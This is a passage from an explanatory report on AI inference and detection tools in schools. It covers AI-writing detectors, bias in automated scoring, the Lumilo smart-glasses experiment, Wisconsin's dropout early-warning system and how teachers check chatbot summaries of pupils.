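Teachers still use these tools widely. In a 2025 survey of American public school teachers in grades 6 to 12, reported by Fortune, 43% used them regularly and another 27% had tried them. In an earlier survey of 460 such teachers, 68% used them regularly, according to Education Week (2024), though the surveys may not be comparable.

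Some teachers act on very weak scores. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) describes a 17-year-old in Maryland whose teacher accused her of using AI and sent her a screenshot showing a 30.76% probability. Taken literally, that score meant she was more than twice as likely not to have used AI as to have used it. NPR also reports that Turnitin tells schools not to use its scores as the sole basis for action against a student.

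Even a low error rate adds up over a school year. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest work and a pupil hands in 30 pieces, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26% if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a pupil's style stays much the same from one essay to the next. Fewer pupils would then get false alarms, but those who did would face more accusations. The student in Maryland faced accusations over three assignments in two classes.

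An accusation can harm a pupil even if the school later drops it. In a survey that Education Week reported in April 2024, 40% of teachers said a pupil had gotten in trouble for how they reacted to such an accusation.

### Why errors fall more heavily on some children

In a Common Sense survey that Education Week described, about 20% of Black American teenagers said a teacher had wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated, compared with 7% of white and 10% of Latino teenagers. These figures are self-reported. Most of those affected said the work had also gone through detection software, so the survey can't separate the software's errors from teachers' own suspicions.

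AI inferences can be wrong more often for some groups because the training data includes too few examples from them. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, trained models to score middle-school pupils' written science answers. They found no bias against English learners when the training data included about 30,000 or about 1,000 examples from that group, but possible problems with about 200. This is encouraging for large groups, but a developer may never have 200 examples from pupils with a rare disability or speakers of a language that few classmates share.

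More data doesn't help if the human labels are biased. Suppose teachers write up one group of pupils for behaviour that they ignore in another. A model trained on disciplinary records will learn to predict who gets written up. If the developer then tests it on more records from the same schools, it will look accurate because those records contain the same bias. Any early-warning system that uses such records carries this risk, including systems like Wisconsin's that predict which pupils will drop out.

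Language models can pick up people's assumptions about pupils from the human-written text they learn from. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four models 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders and asked them to comment as a teacher would. They then submitted the same essays with one sentence added about the pupil, such as that the student was Black, had a learning disability or was unmotivated. When the added sentence concerned race, language or disability, the models often praised more, offered less substantive criticism and assumed limited ability. The four models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama, have since been surpassed by newer ones.

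Leaving out such labels would probably help. When Tan and colleagues gave the models only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent. But other details can act as *proxies* for a characteristic the system was never told about. Long pauses may reflect a slow internet connection at home or a motor impairment, and short replies may come from a child writing in a second language. The essay can also be a proxy. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025), GPT-4o was asked about writers' first-language backgrounds and could answer "uncertain". When it did give an answer, it was right 75% to 87% of the time. On some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native.

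These biases seem to be strongest when a model has little other information about a student. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on descriptions of students. When the descriptions gave minimal information, the models rated immigrant students as less likely to be gifted, by 0.34 on the study's measure. A chatbot that rates a new pupil after three short messages has similarly little information.

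Not every study finds large differences. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) compared essay scores from eight models with human scores and found little bias by race or age in seven of them, although errors differed by up to 5% between groups on some kinds of essay. The essay writers included older adults, and a comparison with human scores can't reveal a bias that the human markers shared. A school therefore needs results for its own tool and its own groups of pupils.

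A cut-off can also affect groups differently even when the model hasn't changed. Meng and colleagues found that pupils with the strongest earlier results were up to 3.26 times as likely to reach the mastery cut-off as those with the weakest. That isn't necessarily an error, since weaker pupils may need more practice. But stricter cut-offs did not reliably narrow the gap between the two groups' results after they moved on, so some of the extra practice may have held pupils back for little benefit.

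### Why a detector can fail in a new school or year

The same detector's alerts are less trustworthy in a school where fewer pupils are stuck. The detector from the start of this section finds 90% of stuck pupils and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In a school where 200 of 1,000 pupils are stuck, it produces 180 true alerts and 40 false ones, so 82% of its alerts are right. If a second school buys it because of that result, but only 20 of its 1,000 pupils are stuck, the share falls to 27%.

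The software around a detector changes as well. In 2005, MATHia's predecessor counted a request for a hint on the first attempt as a wrong answer and lowered the pupil's mastery estimate. By 2021, MATHia did this only for the last hint, which gives the answer, and it made pupils wait a few seconds between hints. Gaming detectors use both mastery estimates and hint requests, so the same behaviour gives the detectors different input values. *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time* measured the effect by training four kinds of model on data from each period. The figures are AUC, the chance that a model scores a clip with gaming higher than a clip without it.

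| Model | Trained and tested on 2005 data | Trained and tested on 2021 data | Trained on 2005 data, tested on 2021 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| XGBoost | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The random forest, which combines many decision trees, was the best model within each period but performed close to chance on the newer data. XGBoost, another method that combines trees, did worse than chance, tending to give higher scores to pupils who weren't gaming than to those who were. A school that looked only at tests within a single period would have chosen a model that failed on the newer data.

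Knowledge-tracing models also become less accurate over time. Lee and colleagues trained models on one school year and tested them on later ones, using records from 2019 to 2024. The neural network that started out most accurate fell by about 0.17 in AUC over four years, while Bayesian knowledge tracing fell by about 0.03 and ended up more accurate. Lee and colleagues couldn't tell what had changed about the pupils or the lessons. Developers can easily refit a knowledge-tracing model because every answer supplies new data, but behaviour detectors are refitted less often because people have to label new examples.

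Detectors don't always become much less accurate when they are used with new pupils. Baker, Corbett and Gowda (2013), in *Generalizing Automated Detection of the Robustness of Student Learning*, tested detectors made for a genetics tutor on a new population of high-school students. A detector of whether students could transfer what they had learned lost little accuracy, but one of how well prepared they were for future learning lost more. According to research reviewed in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, the design of the software may matter more than who the pupils are, at least for detecting gaming. A supplier that redesigns its hints should therefore test its detectors again, even if the same children use the software.

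### Are teachers any better?

Defenders of these tools can reply that teachers misjudge children too. *Accuracy of teachers' judgments of students' cognitive abilities* (2016) combined 33 studies and found an average correlation of 0.43 between teachers' judgements and test results, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.50 for intelligence and 0.34 for creativity. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.43 means that a teacher would place about 64% of pupils in the correct half of the class.

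Teachers are probably better at judging schoolwork, which they see every day. Kaufmann, in *Teachers’ judgment accuracy*, re-examined earlier reviews of how well teachers judge academic achievement and concluded that those reviews had underestimated teachers' accuracy.

Teachers also tend to see each child's traits as more consistent than they are. Südkamp, Praetorius and Spinath (2018), in *Teachers’ judgment accuracy concerning consistent and inconsistent student profiles*, compared 43 teachers' judgements with tests and questionnaires from 743 students. The students' own results included a group whose ability, motivation, anxiety and view of themselves were inconsistent with one another, but no such group appeared in the teachers' judgements. A teacher might wrongly assume, for instance, that a girl who is good at maths is also confident about it.

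Teachers can be biased in much the same ways as the models. Tan and colleagues cite research showing that teachers, especially white teachers, overpraise minority pupils' work and hold back criticism, and that teachers expect less of pupils with learning disabilities and of English learners. Schroeder et al. (2025) knew of no study that had measured how well teachers read pupils' thoughts and feelings during a lesson, so nobody can yet say whether software or a teacher is better at judging whether a child is frustrated.

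The reply has some merit, but it doesn't show that the software is better. A correlation with an intelligence test and a percentage of correctly predicted answers measure different things. For a fair comparison, the teacher and the software would have to assess the same pupils at the same time on the same question, such as whether each child could add fractions without help. Neither should have access to the other's answers. Researchers would then use a separate test to check those answers and count false alarms and missed cases for each group of pupils.

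The test would have to come before anyone acted on either judgement. If a teacher helps a flagged pupil who then passes, a correct alert will look like a false alarm. A wrong alert can also look correct. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026), which is mainly about university students, warns that a risk label can lead staff to offer less support and so cause the failure it predicted. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the same day when the judgement is about a pupil's grasp of fractions, but not when it is that a child will drop out in three years.

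The comparison should also include teachers who can see the software's inference, since that is how schools would use it. If the teacher and the software tend to misjudge different children, the two together could do better than either alone. But if both underestimate a quiet girl who is still learning English, seeing the software's inference will only make the teacher more confident in the mistake.

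## Do pupils gain when teachers see the inferences?

The clearest evidence that pupils gain comes from an experiment with Lumilo, the smart glasses that show teachers a tutoring system's inferences above pupils' heads. According to The Hechinger Report, researchers had found it difficult to prove that data about pupils improves teaching or helps anyone learn. Kenneth Holstein, who designed the glasses, and two colleagues ran the experiment in Pittsburgh-area middle schools and published the results in 2018. They measured the effect of teachers seeing the inferences, but not of teachers changing them.

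### The Lumilo experiment

The results cover 286 pupils in 18 classes taught by eight teachers. The pupils practised solving linear equations with a tutoring system called Lynnette for about an hour, spread over two lessons, and took a test before and after. The classes fell into three groups:

| Condition | What the teacher had |
|---|---|
| Full Lumilo | Glasses with real-time analytics on each pupil's learning, use of help and behaviour |
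| Basic monitoring | Glasses that helped the teacher monitor the class, without the advanced analytics |
| Usual practice | No glasses |

García Mathewson (2018), in *These Glasses Give Teachers Superpowers*, describes a maths teacher using the full version. He saw smiley faces above some pupils, question marks or exclamation points above others, and a few Zzzs. When he tapped the air, a pupil's computer screen appeared in front of him.

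Tes, a British education magazine, reported that pupils learned more when their teacher wore the glasses, and most when the glasses also showed the analytics. Teachers with the analytics spent more of their time with pupils who had scored lower on the first test, and the gap in results between stronger and weaker pupils seemed to narrow. Pupils also gamed the software less when the teacher wore the glasses, even the basic version.

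The experiment was small, with only 18 classes divided among three conditions. Pupils in the same class share a teacher, a timetable and a mood, so the results for 286 pupils are closer to 18 observations than to 286. One unusually attentive class could shift the average for its group. BOLD's *Augmented reality smart glasses to boost learning in the classroom* puts the number of pupils in those classes at 343, so about one in six is missing from the results, perhaps because they were absent for a lesson or a test. The people who ran the experiment had also invented the glasses.

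### Better help, or pupils who know they are watched?

The pupils might have learned more because the teacher's help went to those who needed it. Holstein and colleagues cite classroom research from 1994 which found that a key benefit of tutoring software may be that it frees the teacher to help pupils one at a time. A teacher who knows whom to help should get more out of that time. The shift of attention towards weaker pupils fits this explanation.

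But the pupils might also have worked harder because an adult in a strange headset was watching them. The drop in gaming fits this explanation better, since it happened even when the glasses lacked the analytics.

The three conditions only partly separate the effect of the analytics from that of the headset. Comparing basic monitoring with usual practice gives the combined effect of everything that came with the headset, including its novelty, the sense of being watched and whatever the teacher noticed through it. Comparing the full version with the basic one is more informative because teachers in both groups wore the same glasses, so the extra learning with the full version probably came from the analytics.

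Even then, the analytics may have worked by making teachers' monitoring more effective. A boy who stops work and finds the teacher beside him a minute later will soon realise that the teacher notices when he idles. He might do more algebra for the rest of the lesson even if the teacher hasn't explained any.

The experiment also can't show whether the inferences had to be right for pupils to benefit. Researchers could test this by adding a fourth condition in which the glasses put question marks above pupils at random. If pupils in that condition learned as much as those whose teachers saw the real inferences, the benefit would have come from sending teachers around the room, and the detectors would have added nothing. If watching accounts for most of the gain, a teacher who walks around and looks at screens could get much of it without any AI, and pupils' objections to being monitored would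 count for more.

### Which kind of attention went with learning

Karumbaiah and colleagues later examined what the teachers did, using data from 173 pupils in ten classes. The headset had recorded how often a teacher looked at each pupil, opened that pupil's detailed analytics, and came within four feet of the pupil. The researchers expected visits to matter most, because pupils notice a visit more than a glance.

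Only teachers' use of the detailed analytics was associated with larger learning gains, after controlling for what pupils already knew and how they worked in the software. It accounted for about 3% of the variation in gains. Visits may have mattered too, but they were infrequent, and some were social or congratulatory. Some teachers also helped from across the room, which the headset didn't record as a visit.

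While the glasses were being designed, teachers had said they would rather see a pupil's steps than an estimate of mastery, and the result fits that preference. The detailed screen gives a teacher some idea of what to say to a pupil, while the symbol above the pupil's head only shows where to go.

However, teachers chose which pupils' details to open rather than being assigned pupils at random, so some of the association may come from those choices. For example, teachers said they sometimes opened the details of several high achievers in a row to judge how far the class had got. The researchers also used a statistical procedure to choose which measures to keep, then estimated their effects using data from the same pupils, which tends to make the chosen measures look stronger than they are.

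A successor project may settle some of this. IES's *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024) describes a grant of almost $2 million from the research arm of the U.S. Department of Education. The grant runs from July 2024 to June 2027 and pays for Lumilo 2, which will work with both Lynnette and MATHia. About 60 maths classes in grades 6 to 8 will take part in the project's pilots and experiments, and the researchers plan to assign classes to conditions at random.

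In one experiment, some teachers will see live analytics and others will see figures that don't update during the lesson. In the other, all the teachers will see live analytics, but only some will also get recommendations about whom to help and how. Both groups in each experiment will use a version of the tool, so being watched should affect them about equally. That makes the comparisons cleaner than the one between glasses and no glasses. But neither experiment includes classes without the tool, so they won't show how much a school gains by introducing it.

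### When the dashboard also gives advice

An Estonian study has already compared information with advice, but it measured what teachers did, not what pupils learned. In *Studying teacher withitness in the wild*, Kasepalu, Chejara and colleagues (2023) observed 24 teachers while their pupils talked and wrote a shared document in small groups. All 24 taught a lesson without a dashboard. Nineteen also taught with a dashboard that showed who spoke after whom, the words they used and how much each group was writing. Twelve taught with a version that added alerts and advice.

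In that last version, a trained model rated each group on three aspects of collaboration, such as whether each member was contributing. When a rating was low, a researcher handed the teacher a sheet of paper with the problem and a suggested response, such as talking to a pupil who was doing nothing and finding out why.

The dashboards seem to have corrected some overconfidence. Without one, teachers were fairly sure of their judgements about whether everyone was contributing and whether the groups would finish in time, but half of those judgements were wrong. They became better at telling true statements from false ones when they had the information. What they did next was more surprising:

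| | No dashboard | Information only | Information, alerts and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers who intervened | 11 of 24 (46%) | 14 of 19 (74%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Teachers who helped a group manage its own collaboration | 1 of 24 (4%) | 5 of 19 (26%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Average workload rating, from 0 to 100 | 35.6 | 30.4 | 24.4 |

Kasepalu and colleagues found that advice made no clear difference to how often teachers helped groups with their collaboration, compared with information alone, and that fewer teachers intervened at all. They had expected advice to increase this help. One teacher who received five alerts about two groups nodded, took notes and went on reading the pupils' writing. She said afterwards that she would use the information for feedback. Four of the teachers who did not intervene said they would have done so if the ratings had stayed low for longer. Four said the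 suggestions seemed useful but that they needed time to work out how to use them in a later lesson.

So a teacher may need longer to absorb unfamiliar advice than the lesson allows. Teachers reported a lower workload and felt less frustrated and more successful. That is a benefit, but part of the drop in workload may have occurred because fewer of them intervened. It is also unclear whether the groups suffered, because a group that gets no visit may solve its problems without help.

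These figures are suggestive at best. The difference in how often teachers intervened fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Technical problems, not a random draw, determined which teachers missed a condition. Three of the teachers who intervened with information only had already used the version with advice, and may have been applying what they learned from it. The advice also came from a researcher watching the teacher, which differs from receiving a notification on a screen.

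### Wisconsin's early-warning system

Lumilo and the Estonian dashboards draw inferences about the current lesson, whereas Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicted outcomes over the next four years or more. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports a large evaluation of the Wisconsin system.

From 2012, the state's Department of Public Instruction gave each pupil in grades 5 to 8 a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of graduating from high school on time. The models used more than 40 facts about a pupil and the pupil's school, including test scores, race, family income and school size. Using a cut-off, the department labelled about 11% of pupils high risk, 6% moderate risk and the rest low risk. School counsellors were the main users and relied on the labels to decide which new ninth-graders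 needed attention first. The department recommended that schools start with the high-risk group but did not require it.

The system ranked pupils fairly well. Among about 215,000 eighth-graders whose outcomes are known, nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and just under 70% at high risk. The AUC was 0.80, and a score of 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

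Even so, more than two-thirds of the pupils labelled high risk graduated on time. Some of those warnings may have been right when the system made them, if a school responded and changed the outcome. But the scores were generally too pessimistic, and more so for some pupils than others. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-White pupils around 0.60.

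At the same score, then, a White pupil was more likely to graduate, so a warning about that pupil was more likely to be a false alarm. Because the label was supposed to bring help, this could put non-White pupils at a disadvantage. A school that worked through its list from the lowest score upwards would have reached White pupils before non-White classmates at equal risk. Both scores above fall well inside the high-risk band, so a school that treated everyone in the band alike would have avoided this particular unfairness.

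Counting false alarms another way can reverse the picture. Suppose the system flags many pupils in one group and few in another, with these made-up numbers:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged as high risk | 300 | 50 |
| Flagged, but graduated | 200 | 38 |
| All who graduated | 850 | 950 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 67% | 76% |
| Share of graduates who had been flagged | 24% | 4% |

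Flags are slightly more reliable in group A, but a future graduate in group A is about six times as likely to start high school wrongly flagged. In Wisconsin, 75% of Black pupils and 94% of White pupils graduated on time in 2019–20, so any system that sorts by risk will tend to flag a larger share of Black pupils. Whether this harms them depends on whether the flag leads to tutoring or to low expectations.

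### Did the warnings help anyone graduate?

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares pupils just above and just below the cut-off for the high-risk label. They couldn't simply compare flagged pupils with everyone else, because flagged pupils were already less likely to graduate. With the system's usual margin of error, pupils who scored below about 0.755 were labelled high-risk. A pupil at 0.754 and another at 0.756 are practically the same, but only the first gets the label. If pupils just below the cut-off graduate more often than the trend in scores would predict, the label is probably the reason.

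Being labelled high risk rather than moderate risk raised a pupil's chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect. The estimate for being labelled moderate rather than low risk was 2.2 points, and that interval also included zero.

The study doesn't show that the system failed, because it couldn't distinguish a rise of 5 points from no effect. A rise of that size would be substantial, about equal to the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The result also applies only to pupils near the cut-offs, and provides little evidence about a child with a score of 0.2. Counsellors could see the scores as well as the labels. If they gave the same help to pupils at 0.754 and 0.756, the comparison would have missed the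 effect of that help.

Randomised trials of other early-warning systems have found only modest benefits. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in which about half of 73 Midwestern schools, with roughly 38,000 pupils in all, adopted a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but no improvement in suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) also reports that the system in that trial reduced course failures. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

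Wisconsin DPI switched off the state's dashboards on 12 October 2023. In a letter to districts, it called this a pause while it explored tools that would better meet the needs of staff and pupils, and it did not mention the evaluation.

### Why an accurate prediction may change nothing

A warning can help a pupil graduate only if someone sees it, the school offers extra help, and the help works. Suppose a system flags 100 pupils, of whom 30 would otherwise not graduate on time. Of those 30, 20 attend schools where staff look at the warnings, and 10 of those 20 get extra help. If the help works for one pupil in five, two more pupils graduate on time.

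If a better model raised the number of flagged pupils who really need help from 30 to 40 and nothing else changed, there would still be fewer than three additional graduates. Giving help to every flagged pupil whose school looks at the warnings would produce four, with no improvement in the model. Only the two-thirds in this example resembles a real figure, since about that share of Wisconsin's districts logged in each year, but the calculation shows how a system can predict well and still produce few additional graduates.

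Staff may also be able to guess what a model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues built one model that used everything known about each pupil and another that used only facts about the school and district. Among the 11% of pupils ranked most at risk, 61% of those picked by the first model graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the second. The second model therefore identified a group nearly as needy without using any child's absences, test scores or disciplinary record. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and a counsellor at one of them can probably tell without software that many pupils there are at risk.

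Going by school alone would make it easy to miss a struggling pupil in a successful school. Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that such schools have fewer pupils at risk and counsellors with more time for each. They also caution against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

Finally, the pupil at greatest risk isn't always the one who would benefit most from help. A girl just short of the credits she needs might graduate with a term of tutoring. A boy at much higher risk may have to support his family, and tutoring wouldn't change that. A risk score ranks the boy first without showing why he is at risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should therefore judge such systems by their effects on decisions and outcomes, not just by how well they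 predict.

### What separates the cases

Lumilo had several advantages over Wisconsin's system. Its inferences concerned something a maths teacher could deal with immediately, and the glasses showed the work behind them. The teacher could check an alert by walking over and asking the pupil. A Wisconsin counsellor got a number with no suggested cause, had to find help from whatever the school could afford, and would wait years to learn whether the pupil graduated. The Estonian dashboards fall somewhere between the two. They gave teachers immediate information, which teachers seem to have acted on, but the advice often called for a technique the teacher hadn't practised.

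Acting on a prediction can work even when the outcome is years away. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, where advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial involved university students, however, and the programme combined the data with advisers. They also describe a trial in which a tool recommended the most suitable programme for each jobseeker, but caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. What people do with a prediction may therefore matter more than how early it is made.

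That is a reasonable guess, but these cases can't establish it because they also differ in almost everything else, including the pupils' ages, the stakes and the outcome measured. The case for showing teachers live inferences relies heavily on one experiment, in which pupils practised algebra for an hour. The tool's inventors ran it, using detectors that teachers had helped to tune. A school considering a chatbot dashboard for nine-year-olds' reading can infer from this experiment that such a tool might help, but not by how much.

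## Can a teacher check what the system says?

A teacher with six classes may have about 170 pupils. If each pupil talks to a chatbot during a lesson and the teacher spends two minutes reading each chat, reading them all takes 5 hours 40 minutes. A teacher who used the chatbot once a week with each class would spend most of a working day each week reading chats.

Teachers can reduce their reading by limiting the length of chats. Mike Kentz, who has taught in middle and high schools, caps them at around ten messages to keep grading manageable, according to EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence*. Teachers can also have a language model read the chats and write a few sentences about each. If a summary takes 15 seconds to read, 170 of them take about 43 minutes.

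A summary of a chat is itself an inference, because the model chooses which parts to mention and interprets them. It can go wrong at either step. A teacher can't find an omission by reading the summary more carefully, because the missing part is only in the chat.

Teachers seem to want a summary first and the details on request. Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 American middle-school teachers for *Will It Teach as Intended?*, and one said they would rely on the system's flags instead of checking every pupil. That is sensible with 170 pupils, but it means nobody reads the unflagged chats, so a pupil the system wrongly fails to flag will probably stay overlooked.

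### The parts of a checkable claim

In the summary of the girl's chat about fractions, "misunderstood fraction addition and lost interest", the claim that she lost interest might rest on five short replies such as "ok" and "idk". To check this, the teacher needs a clearly stated claim, the girl's words behind it, an indication of how confident the system is, a way to override the claim, and a log of what changed.

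Each claim has to be presented on its own, so a better tool would list the two halves of this summary separately and let the teacher accept one and reject the other.

When the teacher selects "lost interest", the system should show the five short replies that the label is based on, with their times and the messages around them. The teacher might notice that the chatbot had asked five yes-or-no questions in a row and that the girl took two minutes over each reply. The teacher may also remember seeing her draw fraction bars in her exercise book. Without the questions, the replies would have made her look bored.

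A *statement of confidence* is harder to get right. The teachers who helped design Lumilo found a bare percentage hard to interpret, and a percentage that a language model writes about its own claim is just more generated text. Stating the amount of evidence would probably help more. For example, "five short replies in one chat, no similar pattern in earlier chats" lets a teacher see at once that the evidence is thin.

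The *override* lets the teacher replace "lost interest" with "working on paper". This has no effect unless the software also updates everything that used the original claim, such as the child's engagement rating and the easier task planned for tomorrow.

Checking must also be quick. Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixed User-Centered Approach to Enable Augmented Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, designed a correction feature for MathAIde, a Brazilian app that marks photographs of handwritten maths. Teachers were faster picking from ready-made corrections than fixing the numbers the app had misread, and they preferred picking. The feature's wording also mattered. One teacher thought "report error" sounded like a complaint to the app's makers about a fault, when the purpose was to correct a pupil's mark.

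The *log* keeps the old claim beside the new one. For the girl, it might look like this:

| Time | Who | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14 | System | "Lost interest", from five short replies |
| 10:15 | System | Engagement rating cut from 4 to 2; easier task set for tomorrow |
| 10:31 | Teacher | Opened the five replies |
| 10:32 | Teacher | Changed claim to "working on paper" and restored the rating |
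| 10:32 | System | Cancelled the easier task |

If a child's parents ask what happened, the school can use the log to tell them. The school can also look for patterns across many entries. If teachers reject "lost interest" half the time, the supplier should fix the label or drop it. If teachers have approved hundreds of claims but almost never opened the replies, the school knows that they are approving claims without checking them.

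### How accurate are the summaries?

The best classroom evidence comes from a pilot of Colleague AI, a platform on which pupils talk to a chatbot that their teacher has set up. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describes how 21 teachers in Washington State used it with more than 600 pupils in grades 6 to 12 over seven weeks in spring 2025. The teachers planned the activities, ran them in their own lessons and gave weekly feedback, which the company used to change the product.

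Teachers could read the full chat log, a short summary of one pupil's conversation, or a report called Student Growth Insights, which listed common questions, themes and mistakes for a pupil or a whole class.

They rated more than 140 of the summaries for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and usefulness. Half needed no changes on any of the five, and only four had several problems on more than one. About 90% were fully clear, but only about two-thirds were fully accurate, so at least a fifth must have been fully clear but not fully accurate. This is a problem for a busy teacher, because nothing in a well-written summary prompts a second look.

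If the same rate held for 170 pupils, about 57 summaries would contain some inaccuracy, mostly minor. Reading all the summaries and then opening one chat in five, at two minutes each, would take a teacher about 1 hour 50 minutes. If the teacher picked those 34 chats at random, they would check about 11 of the 57 flawed summaries and leave the other 46 uncorrected. Random checks help the teacher estimate how often the tool is wrong, but they do little to protect any particular child. To do that, the teacher should open the chat whenever the summary is about to change what happens to the pupil.

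The mistakes also followed a pattern. Summaries were weaker when pupils wrote very little or were frustrated with the AI, and teachers found the descriptions of engagement ambiguous. In the individual Growth Insights reports, teachers saw the biggest mismatch between report and pupil when curious pupils had spent their chats testing what the AI could do. The reports tended to describe these pupils as less engaged and in need of academic support. A teacher who knows such a pupil would see that the report was wrong, but a new teacher in September might believe it.

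Teachers got the most from the lists of common questions, which they used to reteach a topic, add an example or practise a particular skill. Mistakes about individual pupils also matter less in a list for the whole class than in a claim about one child. If the list is wrong about two pupils out of 28, the teacher will probably still reteach the right thing. None of the teachers rated the class reports as inaccurate, though 47% of the ratings were only "partly accurate".

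These results are encouraging, but the test conditions favored the product. The teachers were paid volunteers who had helped to shape it, and four of the nine authors worked for the company. The pilot relied on teachers' own accounts and usage logs, and no one observed the lessons. Teachers' ratings of a summary also depend on how closely they read the chat, so they may have missed omissions in summaries of long chats.

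### Do people open the evidence?

A small Finnish study looked more closely at how people check. For a University of Turku master's thesis, *Design and Study of Evidence-Linked AI Support for Reviewing Multi-Source Student Synthesis*, Tahir (2026) built a panel that compared students' essays on biodiversity loss with 12 ideas the essays were supposed to cover. The panel showed whether the essay covered each idea, with a card that opened to give the AI's reasoning and the passage it relied on.

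Only three people tested it. All were affiliated with the university, and only one was also a schoolteacher. The essays came from a university course. Each person reviewed two essays without the AI, the same two with it, and then a new one with it.

All three checked the AI's claims against the student's text, unprompted, before accepting them. They found the AI's short assessment of the essay and the table of ideas covered most useful. Whether they thought a claim was good enough to use depended largely on its link to the supporting passage, and they had less confidence in claims without one. The percentages for the whole group confused all three because they couldn't tell where the numbers came from.

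Their click records are less reassuring. One reviewer opened four evidence cards for the first essay and five for the third. Another opened none for the first. The schoolteacher opened none for her third essay, the only one she hadn't already reviewed by hand. Tahir suggests that she may have come to trust the panel more as the session went on. She may also have checked by reading the essay itself, since all three reviewers began the new essay that way. Three people are too few to show whether reviewers check less as they use the system, but the worry is plausible if this could happen within one session.

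The reviewers also had far more time than a teacher would. They spent seven minutes on each of the first essays with the panel, and at that pace one essay from each of 170 pupils would take 19 hours 50 minutes.

Tahir reports that in an early version of the panel, the language model had to check that each passage it quoted appeared in the student's essay. It sometimes confirmed quotations that weren't there. Tahir therefore replaced this check with an ordinary program that compares each quotation with the essay, and none of the reviewers found an invented quotation.

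A genuine quotation can still fail to support the claim. The reviewers found cases where the panel counted an idea as covered even though the passage dealt with only part of it. Software can check whether a child wrote certain words, but a person has to judge whether the words show what the AI claims.

In *LearnLens*, Srivastava, Jain and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they showed two sixth-grade science teachers a dashboard of pupils' written answers. The teachers liked seeing the answers word for word and trusted the AI to summarise them, but they were wary of its teaching advice, which would have to come from something other than the answers.

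One summary reported that a pupil had described absorption as involving electrons, and suggested confusion with chemical reactions or bonding. One teacher remarked that the pupils didn't even know about reactions or bonding, while the other called the feature very helpful. Both had a point, since the answer was odd enough to deserve attention but the suggested cause was doubtful. The teachers could judge the answer separately from the suggested cause because the summary included what the pupil had said.

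### Limits set in advance

A teacher might try to prevent problems by giving the chatbot instructions, instead of checking everything afterwards. Riahi and colleagues tested this in workshops in summer 2026. Each of the 27 teachers had about an hour to set up and try out a chatbot, mainly by describing its purpose and writing rules for it. Teachers typically told it to refuse off-topic questions or to avoid giving direct answers.

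The researchers then scored how well the chatbots' replies matched the instructions:

| What the replies had to match | Chatbots that passed, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| The question asked | 24 (89%) |
| The personality and tone the teacher chose | 22 (81%) |
| The teacher's rules | 19 (70%) |
| The teacher's purpose | 16 (59%) |

The chatbots were better at matching the tone a teacher wanted than at following the teacher's rules about what to do. In one group, a chatbot about the water cycle correctly refused an off-topic question. But another teacher wrote a rule against giving the answer and found that one language model followed it while another gave the answer anyway. Teachers could choose between six models, so a rule that had worked could fail if someone switched models.

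The exact percentages are uncertain. A purpose such as "help pupils plan an experiment" describes a whole lesson, and a single good reply may serve only part of it, which could explain the low score. Teachers wrote the messages while testing their own chatbots, and pupils might push harder against the rules. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also did most of the scoring. Riahi and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings on a sample and found 83% exact agreement after revising the instructions. But two researchers had reviewed the model's scores and reasons, which may have biased their judgements towards its scores.

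Still, the result matters for oversight because a language model usually, but not always, follows a written rule. A teacher therefore needs to test the rule with the model that pupils will use, and test it again after an update. The same applies to rules about inferences. If a school doesn't want a chatbot's summaries to comment on children's moods, telling the model not to will probably work most of the time, but it's safer to have the developer remove the mood field from the dashboard.

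### Which decision is the teacher overseeing?

Teachers themselves don't always spell out what they would control. Kadir, Liow and colleagues (2026), in *From Misconceptions to Evidence*, examined four ideas for AI science apps from a workshop for teachers. All four set out what the pupil would do and what evidence the app would produce, but they were less complete about who would decide what:

| Proposed app | What the teacher controls | Safeguard |
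|---|---|---|
| Questions on designing an experiment | Not stated | Not stated |
| Guided talk about the particle model of matter | Not stated | Privacy |
| Check of what pupils need to know before chemistry calculations | Which concepts the app tests | Not stated |
| Physics scenarios and pupils' video investigations | The grade | Human review |

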